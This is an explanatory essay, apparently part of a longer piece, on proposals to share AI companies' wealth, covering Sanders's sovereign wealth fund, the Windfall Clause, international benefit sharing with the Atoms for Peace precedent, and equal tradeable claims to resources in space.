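Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) objects that companies would have to create and hand over stock regardless of what their charters allowed or their shareholders wanted. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to give the fund half. The company would lose no cash, but the stake of someone who held 10 shares would fall from 10% to 5%.

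President Trump has praised the idea of a public stake but has not published a plan. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reports that he was exploring government investments in AI companies. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* notes that his administration had already taken stakes in Intel, IBM and several quantum-computing and minerals companies. In February 2025 he called for a national wealth fund, without mentioning AI. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose criticisms Leddy summarises, points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. Anthropic has also called for "national sovereign wealth funds". According to Fortune (2026), Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders went public, so the companies were not simply reacting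 to Sanders.

Sanders's Act was still a bill in late August, when the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, published a review. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Service warned in the review that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. The outcome would probably depend on whether the levy is a tax, which Congress may impose, or a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The Service also found that no details of Trump's talks with the industry were public as of July.

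### What the shares would pay

OpenAI's funding round in March valued the company at $852 billion, so 5% of it is worth $42.6 billion. Dividing that among about 342 million Americans would give each person a single payment of about $125. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each person would get about $5 a year.

Sanders's figures are much larger. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and suggests initially paying out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, enough to cover a $1,000 dividend for everyone, which would cost about $342 billion. The payment would be yearly, despite the title of Reason's article. At $1,000 a month, the fund would run out in less than two years.

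The table compares these payments with total American wages and salaries, which are roughly $13 trillion a year. The second row assumes that all the companies Sanders wants to tax gave 5% of their shares, as Altman suggested for the leading developers. Sanders's list is longer, so this row is an upper limit on what Altman's plan would raise at current prices.

| Fund | Value | Paid out each year | Per person each year | Compared with all US wages |
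|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, paying 4% | $42.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 | 0.01% |
| 5% of every company Sanders would tax, paying 4% | $700 billion | $28 billion | $82 | 0.2% |
| 50% of those companies, paying 5% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 | 2.7% |
| The same fund after its shares lose a quarter of their value | $5.25 trillion | $263 billion | $768 | 2% |

None of these funds could replace people's wages. At a payout of 5%, that would take a fund of $260 trillion, about 37 times the size of the one Sanders proposes. But people would need to replace most of their wages only if AI did most of the work, and the funds' shares in AI companies would probably then be worth far more than they are today. This makes shares useful insurance, because they would pay most when people most needed the money. The insurance could still fail if AI developers competed so hard that their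 own profits stayed small and the gains went to their business customers. OpenAI's plan to invest in companies that use AI is better protected against this than a fund that holds only AI companies.

The last row of the table shows the fund losing a quarter of its value. The PHLX index of chip companies fell by that much over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026), and it had fallen by more than a third in 2022. Sanders's fund would hold more than chip companies, so it might have fallen by more or less. After such a fall, the commission running the fund could cut the dividend by about $255, or keep paying $1,000, which would take 6.5% of the fund's reduced value each year.

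Sanders's office says that if share values fall, the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, but a family of four that relied on the dividend would lose about $1,000 a year, possibly in a recession caused by the same crash.

The fund would also need cash to pay people. Many fast-growing technology companies pay no dividends, and Fortune describes the leading AI start-ups as "massively unprofitable". If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares. Selling 5% of its remaining shares each year would reduce its stake in each company from 50% to below 25% within 14 years. Rising share prices could maintain the fund's value, but the public would still own a shrinking share of each company.

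How the public gets the shares matters as much as how many it gets. Suppose the government borrowed $42.6 billion at 4% interest to buy 5% of OpenAI at the market price. The interest would be $1.7 billion a year, equal to the fund's annual payout, so citizens would gain only if the shares grew in value. A gift or a levy makes the public richer immediately because the existing shareholders pay for it.

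### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money if it restricts what the company can sell. Axios makes this point about OpenAI's offer, which would give the government "a vested interest" when it decided whether to limit the release of a model. News of the offer came only days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware. The federal government also buys from AI companies, taxes and investigates them, and can sue or subsidise them. DeHaven doesn't think it can do all this neutrally while it owns their shares.

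The conflict grows with the public's stake. Suppose that delaying a dangerous model would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. If the public owned 5% of OpenAI, it would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12 per person. If it owned Sanders's fund, it would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per person, and the yearly dividend would fall by about $100. Politicians would know that voters who would happily give up $12 for safety might hesitate to give up $2,000.

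The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it loses revenue when it slows a profitable company down, but it still regulates companies. A further 5% stake would add fairly little to this conflict of interest, which every tax-collecting government has. This argument is weaker for a 50% stake. Sanders would answer that a half-owner doesn't have to rely on regulation, because it can use its votes to stop a dangerous release. He says that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". But owning half the company would also give the government a large financial reason not to use that power.

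Another objection is that the state and the companies would gradually merge. Officials would have reasons to give contracts to companies that the public partly owned, to protect them from competitors and to rescue them if they failed. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. If so, giving the government 5% of their shares could be a low price for it. Altman's suggestion that every leading developer give the same percentage would help a little, because the government would have less reason to favor one of them over another, but it would still have a reason to favor all of them over a new company in which it owned nothing.

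Voting shares raise the separate problem of who casts the votes. The President would nominate the seven commissioners of Sanders's fund from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would vote the public's shares and have representatives on company boards. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* objects to so few people having so much influence. The commission would also be an obvious target for a president who wanted to control the country's most powerful AI. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could label the company's products a supply-chain risk and order them removed, but it had no vote on the company's limits on military use. With half the votes, the government could have tried to replace the people who set those limits.

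The votes matter a great deal to Sanders because he thinks fewer than a dozen technology "oligarchs" now make decisions that belong to the public. Seven commissioners chosen by elected politicians would have a better claim to make those decisions than a company's founders. Whether giving them that power would be safer depends on details such as whether the President could dismiss them.

The government could avoid the problem by taking non-voting shares, which would spread the gains without changing who controls the company. But the public would have to trust the controlling shareholders, who could pay themselves enormous salaries or move the most profitable work into a new company in which the public had no stake. A non-voting fund would therefore need legal protection, such as a right to equal treatment with other shareholders and the power to sue if it didn't get it.

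### The Windfall Clause

A company can also keep all its shares and sign a Windfall Clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how such a contract could work. It suggests that a windfall starts when a firm's yearly profit reaches about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the threshold rises as the world economy grows. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, which puts the threshold at about $1.2 trillion. The Future of Life Institute has noted that even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of it.

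The payments work like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Band, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
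| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm gives away a little under 10% of its pre-tax profit. The 1% rate is about what large American companies already give to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below a typical corporate tax rate. The small early payments also have a legal purpose, because a firm that has paid for years would find it hard to argue in court that it never meant the contract to be binding. Since the total payment doesn't jump at any threshold, a firm always keeps more money if it earns more.

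O'Keefe and colleagues offer these bands as an illustration, but the bands have one large gap because they apply to each firm separately. If one company's profits equaled 9% of world output, it would owe about 1.6% of world output, or $1.9 trillion at today's level. Ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would earn the same total but together owe only 0.08% of world output, or $96 billion. Competition among AI companies is good for other reasons, but here it would cut the donations by about 95% without making workers any less likely to lose their jobs.

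#### Why a firm would be allowed to sign, and why it might want to

The report argues that company directors could sign a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, despite their duty to act in the corporation's interests. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgment. They do expect donations to be reasonable, and they have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a guide. Crucially, courts judge a decision by what directors expected it to cost when they made it.

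The clause looked cheap on that basis. Suppose that in 2019 a firm had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion profit in 2060 and every year after that. O'Keefe and his co-authors put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, using a discount rate of 10% a year because money far in the future is worth less today. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million in the same dollars. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, though nobody could have known that when the company granted them.

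The argument gets weaker as AI companies get closer to a windfall. If the firm had a 10% chance of earning the same profit, starting in ten years instead of 41, the same method would give an expected cost of about $170 billion, a fifth of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. Directors would struggle to describe a commitment that large as an ordinary gift. O'Keefe and his co-authors anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, since a company is most willing to sign while it thinks a windfall is very unlikely.

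They give several reasons why signing might still be good business.

- Customers may prefer a company that has promised to share its gains.
- Skilled researchers may too, and may accept less pay to work there. In one study that the report cites, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one.
- A government may be less inclined to seize or heavily tax a company that has already promised to give a lot away.

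The third reason has a precedent. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium for the first atomic bombs that it feared criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. A contract signed in advance, with named recipients who can sue for their money, would be harder to refuse quietly.

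The recipients might have to sue to enforce the contract. A company could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary or selling its best AI to a firm that had not signed. O'Keefe and his co-authors would write the contract to cover subsidiaries and count the proceeds of a sale as profit. They also suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in the lawsuit, which assumes that the company would obey that part of the contract. They say less about a company powerful enough to intimidate a court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that courts may have no satisfactory remedy even if they rule against the company.

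### When firms gain by signing

Firms might have a stronger reason than goodwill to sign a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to show that a clause can make a race between AI developers less dangerous and leave the firms better off. It starts from an existing model of such a race, in which each firm chooses how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. The fastest firm wins, and its level of safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

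The model's results depend on how much firms hate losing. If they think a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster, their "enmity" is 0.5. When all the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second firm divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, because its rival could overtake it if it were any safer. This leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

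A Windfall Clause lowers the stakes because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the loser also values somewhat. The example below uses two firms that think donations are 20% as bad as a disaster. Its figures follow from the model's formulas, with winning safely and keeping everything valued at 1.

| Share of the prize that firms pledge | Chance of disaster | Expected value to the winner | Expected value to the loser |
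|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

With a pledge of 65%, the winner gives away most of the prize but still does more than twice as well as before, because the prize survives. The loser gains even more. In this example, a larger pledge would cost the winner money without adding any safety.

Bova and colleagues find that firms have a reason to sign the clause under a wide range of assumptions, and more often when the race is more dangerous, such as when more firms take part. If firms sign before they know who is ahead, the most effective pledge is to donate the whole prize. In the paper's main example, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, even that pledge makes both firms better off as long as they think donations are no more than 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms that signed early rarely want to drop the clause once they learn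 who is ahead, though the winner would often like to weaken it. The exception is a firm with such a large lead that it can take full safety precautions anyway, because it gains nothing from the clause and loses money by signing.

The clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects a firm that signs from being undercut by one that doesn't, but it also means any one firm can block the scheme by refusing. An American clause would have no effect unless Chinese laboratories signed too. The model also assumes that a firm can make AI completely safe by accepting a delay, that everybody agrees on how large the danger is, and that the winner keeps its promise. Executives who thought the risk was 2% would see much less reason to sign than those who thought it was 60%. The result is best understood as showing that generosity and self-interest can coincide, but it doesn't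 establish how often they do.

Whether a windfall clause eases or worsens the AI race could depend on who controls the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* considers a version in which the winning company's chief executive decides where the donations go. Winning would then bring enormous influence as well as profit, so each executive would have more reason to race. O'Keefe and his co-authors want independent distributors and some public say in how they spend the money. This avoids the problem but gives companies less reason to join.

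According to that critique, no firm was known to have signed a Windfall Clause or anything like it. The nearest precedent was OpenAI's cap on profits. When the company created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the arm. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* describes how the caps disappeared when the company restructured. Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI's foundation instead promised $25 billion for curing diseases and helping society cope with AI, including possible job losses.

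That is a great deal of money, but it's a fixed sum, whereas the amount above a cap grows with the company. The foundation also owns shares in OpenAI, so it will still gain, along with the other shareholders, if the company does well. The caps were easy to accept in 2019, when a hundredfold return seemed remote, but they became an obstacle once investors thought it might happen. Other voluntary pledges could fail in the same way, because a pledge that a company can renegotiate with its investors is much weaker than a contract that outsiders can enforce.

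### Taxes and payments after the profits arrive

O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that taxes have advantages over a private pledge. Voters can decide how much to collect and what to spend it on, and a state has inspectors, courts and police to make companies pay. A tax also applies to firms that would never have signed a pledge. A state can tax the gains wherever they arise, including at an insurer that has replaced its clerks with AI, while people setting up a fund or a pledge have to guess in advance which companies will matter.

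The tax would be hard to pass once it is needed. A company that earns several per cent of world output can pay for a lot of lobbying, and it might move its profits abroad. Governments could reduce this risk by passing the tax now with a high threshold, so that it costs companies almost nothing until their profits become extraordinary. This would in effect turn the Windfall Clause into law. A later legislature could repeal the tax, but companies would have to campaign openly for the repeal, and people already receiving the money would have a reason to oppose them. Their opposition might not count, however, if the economy no longer needed their work.

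A 2.6% tax on wages would raise the $342 billion needed for a $1,000 dividend today, but it would raise less as AI replaced workers, just as more people needed help. OpenAI recognises this in its April paper and calls for higher taxes on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell shares or other assets. Economists disagree about whether to tax companies or their owners. Some think the ideal tax on corporate profits is zero, because many shareholders are not rich and a government can tax the wealthy ones directly. But a few giant AI companies are easier to keep track of than millions of shareholders, some of whom live abroad.

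Governments also have to decide who gets the payments. The simplest scheme is a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same regular amount whether or not they work. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, has called for universal payments as a response to job losses. Recipients don't have to prove that they need the money, and they keep it when they find work. But while most people still have jobs, equal payments do little to protect those who lose theirs. A clerk who loses a $60,000 salary and receives $1,000 is $59,000 worse off, while a neighbour who kept the same salary is $1,000 better off.

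Suppose AI had put ten million Americans out of work. If the government divided the $342 billion among them alone, each would get about $34,000 a year, which is enough to live on in much of the country. Officials would have to judge who had lost a job to AI rather than for some other reason, and many people would miss out, including students who never found a first job. The payments might also discourage some people from looking for work while there was still work to find. These drawbacks matter less as job losses spread, because paying most people is nearly the same as paying everyone, but $342 billion would then be far too little for them all to live on.

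## Sharing with other countries and dividing resources in space

A national dividend goes only to people in the country that pays it. If an American company's AI model takes over the work of call centres in Manila, the wages staff there used to earn become profits in the United States. Congress can tax those profits and use the revenue to pay Americans a dividend. The Philippine government can tax what local customers buy, but it has no claim on the company's shares.

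Even a large gift is small when divided among everyone in the world. Diamandis (2026), in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, describes a Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic announced in October, which would hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. He counts it among the first serious attempts to give ordinary Americans a piece of the AI economy. Reports valued the company at $1.5–2 trillion, so the fund would hold $75–100 billion. That is about $220–290 for each American, or $9–12 for each person on Earth.

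The same money would help people in poor countries much more, however. The $342 billion that would pay every American $1,000 a year could instead pay a dollar a day to about 937 million people, more than the roughly 800 million who live in extreme poverty. The dividend would raise the income of an American earning $50,000 by 2%, while a dollar a day would raise the income of someone living on $1,000 a year by more than 36%.

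### What countries could share, and why they might

Money is only one of the things that a country with leading AI companies could share.

| What is shared | What the recipients can do with it | What the giver risks | How the giver could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy whatever they need most | Corrupt officials may steal it, and voters at home may resent it | Stop the next payment |
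| Access to models | Use AI doctors, tutors and engineers | Some users will misuse the models or train copies on their answers | Close the accounts |
| Compute | Run and train their own models under their own laws | A recipient may train something dangerous | With difficulty, once the chips are abroad |
| A say in decisions | Help to set the rules for everyone | Decisions become slower, and some go against the giver | Leave the agreement |

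The shared resources that give recipients the most independence are also the hardest to take back. A hospital in Ghana that relies on an American model could lose access overnight in a trade dispute. A data centre in Accra running Ghana's own model would keep working, but Ghana could also use it to train a model that its neighbours consider dangerous.

Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI discuss these trade-offs in a 2025 report, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They find three common motives for sharing: to support development in poorer countries, to give countries more control over their own technology, and to serve the giver's foreign policy.

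The fairness argument for sharing applies even if the giver gets nothing back. People all over the world wrote the text that AI companies used to train their models, and would suffer if one of those models caused a catastrophe. Very few of them have had any say in how much risk the companies take.

A government might also share in return for cooperation. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario by the AI Futures Project, other countries follow the safety rules agreed by the United States and China. In exchange, as Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A*, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it generates. They have much less say in decisions, and Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

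Alexander adds that the offer isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI by itself. A coalition that shared only to buy cooperation would give little or nothing to countries with little to withhold. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, so its cooperation is worth a lot, but Malawi has nothing comparable. The poorest countries therefore have to rely mostly on the argument from fairness, which gives them the least bargaining power.

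The remaining motive for sharing is to avoid conflict. A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it poor and defenceless has a reason to race, steal the technology or attack the rival's data centres. Forethought's *How to make the future better* suggests protecting countries' sovereignty after AGI so that they feel less need to build it themselves. But a country that makes a promise now may later be strong enough to ignore it. Shares that foreigners already hold, or data centres already on their soil, would be more convincing than a pledge to pay them after the race is won.

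### The precedent of Atoms for Peace

Governments have tried before to exchange the benefits of a dangerous technology for restraint. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium and other nuclear materials to a new international agency. The agency would store the materials and use them for medicine, farming and electricity generation, particularly in regions short of power. The donations would also leave less material available for bombs.

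The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but the great powers never handed over their stockpiles to it. In 2019, the agency opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan as a reserve for countries whose normal supply fails. Most sharing happened through deals between individual governments. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries, supplied research reactors and fuel, and trained thousands of foreign scientists and engineers.

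Hospitals and laboratories around the world benefited from this. The poor mostly didn't get cheap electricity, because reactors were expensive and needed strong grids and skilled staff. More than seventy years after the speech, Africa has one working nuclear power station, in South Africa. A country that receives free access to an AI model could have a similar problem if its clinics lack electricity, internet connections or staff who can act on the model's advice.

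The programme also spread the means to make weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium made in the reactor for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, along with fuel enriched enough to use in a bomb. American officials later spent decades persuading countries to return such fuel.

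Political scientists disagree about how much the sharing contributed to proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both can be true, since help may make a bomb easier to build but also give a country more to lose if it is caught building one.

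Governments probably made a mistake by exporting nuclear reactors before agreeing on strong inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers peaceful technology to states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections, opened for signature only in 1968. By then India had been running its reactor for eight years, and it never signed.

A government can let other countries use an AI model without giving them the model itself. A foreign doctor can use a model that stays in a guarded data centre, and the operator can refuse dangerous requests or close the account. If the operator hands over the weights, it loses that control faster than any uranium exporter did, because anyone who has the weights can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. Sharing money and access is therefore safer, but recipients that remember being cut off from other technologies will ask for compute and weights.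 One possible compromise, which Plan A adopts, is to install chips abroad under joint inspection.

Existing sharing arrangements are tiny by comparison. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies for AI in the public interest, began at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The initial commitments equal about five cents for each person in the world, and less than a hundredth of the value of the stake OpenAI offered Washington. That is enough to fund useful datasets and open software, but too little to replace people's wages.

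### Who owns what lies beyond Earth

These proposals all divide only Earth's economy. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of more than a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. If AI could design spacecraft and run mines and factories without human crews, nearly all the resources that people could ever use would be beyond Earth, and even a perfectly fair division of Earth's economy would leave most of them undivided.

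The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as territory, and says that exploration should benefit all countries. It doesn't say clearly whether a company may own what it mines there. The United States decided in 2015 that American companies may own what they mine, and later wrote the same view into the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space.

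Jardine, in *Lunar Takes #2*, counts 76 countries that have signed the Accords and 13 that have joined a rival lunar research station. Only five countries have landed on the Moon, so most signatories are helping to write rules for a place they cannot reach. Dowson, in *Who owns the skies?*, expects the new space race to worsen global inequality and wants governments to treat space again as a place for all humankind.

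According to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. The first country to build industry in space would have more chances to learn from its mistakes and could take scarce orbits. It could also make equipment there, so each new factory would need fewer launches from Earth. It might stop rivals from following, though they could respond by jamming or hacking its satellites or attacking its launch sites.

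Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global agreements explicitly temporary. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable resources out of reach each year, so waiting a century would lose only about 0.000002% of them. But every country capable of leaving would have to wait. If one country ignored the agreement, it might take the best places before the others arrived.

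### Equal claims that people can sell

In an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* discusses how to divide these resources. Alexander says the team kept this material out of the main text because descriptions of galaxy auctions might put off policymakers in Washington. By this stage of the scenario, people have superintelligent advisers they can trust, which help governments negotiate a space treaty.

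The central idea is to give everyone an equal claim to resources in space and let people trade their claims. By one rough estimate, settlers from Earth could reach as much matter as 20 billion Milky Ways contain. If ten billion people were alive, each would own the equivalent of two galaxies. Someone who wanted to build a civilisation could buy more claims from someone who would rather have a house by the sea. Universal rules would forbid slavery and torture, regardless of who owned a galaxy.

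The supplement and the epilogue also consider several changes to this basic design.

- People might have to wait before they could sell, so that nobody gave away a galaxy in the first week for a new car.
- Governments could distribute 10% of the resources at once, another 10% after a century, another 10% after a millennium, and so on.
- In a plan that the epilogue mentions, 10% of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically.

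Equal claims have a big advantage over a division by bargaining power. If countries and companies expected to receive whatever they could seize or demand, they would spend the most dangerous years of AI development strengthening their positions. A person who is sure of an equal share gains less from racing. But equal claims can be traded, so people who are rich when trading begins can still end up with far more than anyone else, and the epilogue accepts that some will.

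#### Whether anyone could afford the galaxies

Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the investor who founded Situational Awareness, said he was saving money to buy galaxies.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that such buyers could buy out more than a small minority, because there might not be enough money on Earth. All the world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion today. If the rich spent a tenth of that on half of the ten billion claims, they could pay $10,000 for each one. Alexander says that the citizen's dividend in Plan A reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035, so hardly anyone would need $10,000 badly enough to sell a claim to two galaxies.

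The buyers would also be richer by then. If assets had grown a thousandfold, the same calculation would give a price of $10 million, or about six years' dividend, and many more people might accept. The doubt about affordability is also in tension with the fear of a rich elite, because ownership stays fairly equal if claims are too expensive for anyone to buy in bulk, but could become extremely concentrated if they are cheap.

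### Logarithmic and linear preferences

Whether people sell depends on how much they value having more. Someone has logarithmic preferences if every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount to their welfare. Going from one house to ten would then matter as much as going from ten to a hundred. Most people's desire for comfort is probably roughly logarithmic. Someone has linear preferences if each extra unit is worth as much as the last. A person who wants as many happy lives as possible might value galaxies this way, because a second galaxy could hold as many lives as the first.

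Suppose the reachable resources total 10²⁰ times what one comfortable life requires, and someone with logarithmic preferences gains one point from each tenfold increase above that level. The points column is then the base-10 logarithm of the resources held, measured in multiples of that level.

| Share of all resources | Logarithmic welfare | Portion of the maximum kept | Portion kept with linear preferences |
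|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 points | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 19.7 points | 98.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 18 points | 90% | 1% |
| One ten-billionth | 10 points | 50% | 0.00000001% |

A person who received 1% of the universe would get nine-tenths of the value they could hope for if their preferences were logarithmic in resources, but only 1% if their preferences were linear.

The exact percentages depend on what level of resources counts as zero points. A small share is nearly as good as a large one only when the total is enormous. If the total were only 1,000 times what a comfortable life requires, the maximum would be three points, and a 1% share would provide one of them.

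#### A trade that leaves both groups better off

Differences like these make compromise easier, but they aren't enough for a trade. If people owned only galaxies, a person with logarithmic preferences would still lose a little by giving one away, so the other side has to offer something else in return, such as assets on Earth or insurance.

Here is an example of insurance, with invented numbers. Two equally large groups have to agree on how to divide resources before anyone knows whether settling other stars is possible. There is a 50% chance that it is, which would give them 1,000,000 units to divide. Otherwise they have only the 100 units near Earth. One group has logarithmic preferences and the other has linear preferences.

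| Agreement | Group | Units if settlement fails | Units if settlement works | Expected value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Logarithmic | 50 | 500,000 | 3.70 points |
| Equal split | Linear | 50 | 500,000 | 250,025 units |
| After a trade | Logarithmic | 90 | 400,000 | 3.78 points |
| After a trade | Linear | 10 | 600,000 | 300,005 units |

The logarithmic group takes most of the resources in the poor future, where they matter a great deal to it, and gives up a fifth of its share in the rich future, where the loss matters little. It values this trade as much as having 20% more resources in both futures. The linear group's expected holdings also rise by 20%, because almost everything it cares about is in the rich future.

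This trade is possible only while both groups are uncertain whether settlement will work. Once they knew it did, the linear group would have nothing to gain by offering insurance. That is a reason to negotiate early, which is in tension with the advice to delay decisions about space. Governments might reconcile the two by letting people make such contracts early while leaving most resources unallocated.

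Two groups that value resources linearly can gain by combining their aims. Suppose one wants the universe full of happiness and the other wants it full of knowledge. If they split it evenly, each gets 50% of what it could have had. If they could design a civilisation that each group considered 70% as good as one devoted to its own aim, both would prefer to build that everywhere.

### The objection to a permanent underclass

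The harshest criticism of the epilogue comes from *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply on the forum LessWrong whose original title warned against a permanent underclass, "even a rich one". Its author objects to calling the inequality in Plan A's future acceptable. They still think humanity would be lucky to get that future, which they place between the 95th and 99th percentile of the outcomes they expect.

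They mainly argue that space resources will determine how long people live. Luxuries have diminishing returns, since nobody gets much from a hundredth mansion. But a mind needs energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one. If an extra year of life is worth about the same however long a person has already lived, people's preferences for resources are much closer to linear than the market in claims assumes. The owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AGI arrived.

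It is hard to know whether the billionth year of life would be worth as much as the fiftieth. Someone who had already done everything they wanted to do might value it less. A person who sold their claim to a galaxy in 2040 would have to guess, and if they guessed wrong, they could never buy it back. The comparison with Russia's voucher privatisation is apt because people there also sold something whose value they couldn't judge.

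The reply also makes a political argument. Phrases lose their qualifications as they spread, so "a permanent underclass is fine if everyone is rich" could become "a permanent underclass is fine". People who believe that AGI will freeze everyone's wealth also have a reason to grab as much as they can beforehand, including by opposing safety measures that would delay their profits. The reward for altruists is unlikely to change this, since people would learn to look altruistic by whatever measure the judges used.

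A commenter on the reply goes further and argues that property is power, so the rich would use their galaxies to get laws that made them even richer. Another LessWrong post, *On Owning Galaxies*, doubts that today's property rights would survive superintelligence. If they don't, people saving up for galaxies may be wasting their effort.

#### Shares that nobody can sell

The reply's first remedy is to ban people from selling, mortgaging or leasing their claims. Most countries already ban people from selling their organs, and Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits. But a ban would also prevent trades that leave both sides better off, and a person with no interest in galaxies would have to keep their two.

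A partial ban might capture most of the benefit of both approaches. Suppose the law let people sell up to nine-tenths of their original claim. In the earlier table, a person with logarithmic preferences and an equal share had ten points, and would still have nine after selling the maximum. Linear buyers could still acquire up to 90% of the universe. The partial ban would not satisfy someone who values years of life linearly, because a seller would still lose nine-tenths of those years.

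The second remedy is to allocate space in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light years, then the next 1,000, and so on. If stars were evenly spread, the second shell would hold seven times as many stars as the first, and the third nineteen times as many. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a bad first decision would affect only a small part of one galaxy.

Critics of this idea point out that people might clone themselves to qualify for more shares in later rounds. The reply suggests counting all of a person's clones as one claimant. That rule would require deciding when a clone that lives its own life, perhaps for 10,000 years, becomes a different person.

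### Values that become permanent

Equal claims would also give galaxies to people whose values others find repellent. The commenter who doubts that anyone could afford the galaxies worries about handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, and thinks rules against slavery and torture are far from enough. A defender of the plan replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out war of ideas over who gets everything, and that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than religious wars did. The defender also expects dogmatic settlers to change their views within a few thousand years.

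AI could prevent religions from changing. In the same discussion, the researcher Wei Dai suggests that a believer might tell an obedient AI to keep them faithful to their religion forever. Others might copy the practice to show that they are just as loyal, so it could spread without anyone in the community planning for the long term. Past religions changed partly because parents couldn't control what their children came to believe. An AI that chose everything the children read might control their beliefs for a billion years.

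One proposed answer is a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. It would be hard to apply, because the fundamentalists would say they understand perfectly well. A right to leave any settlement might be easier to enforce, though it would do little for people raised never to want to leave.

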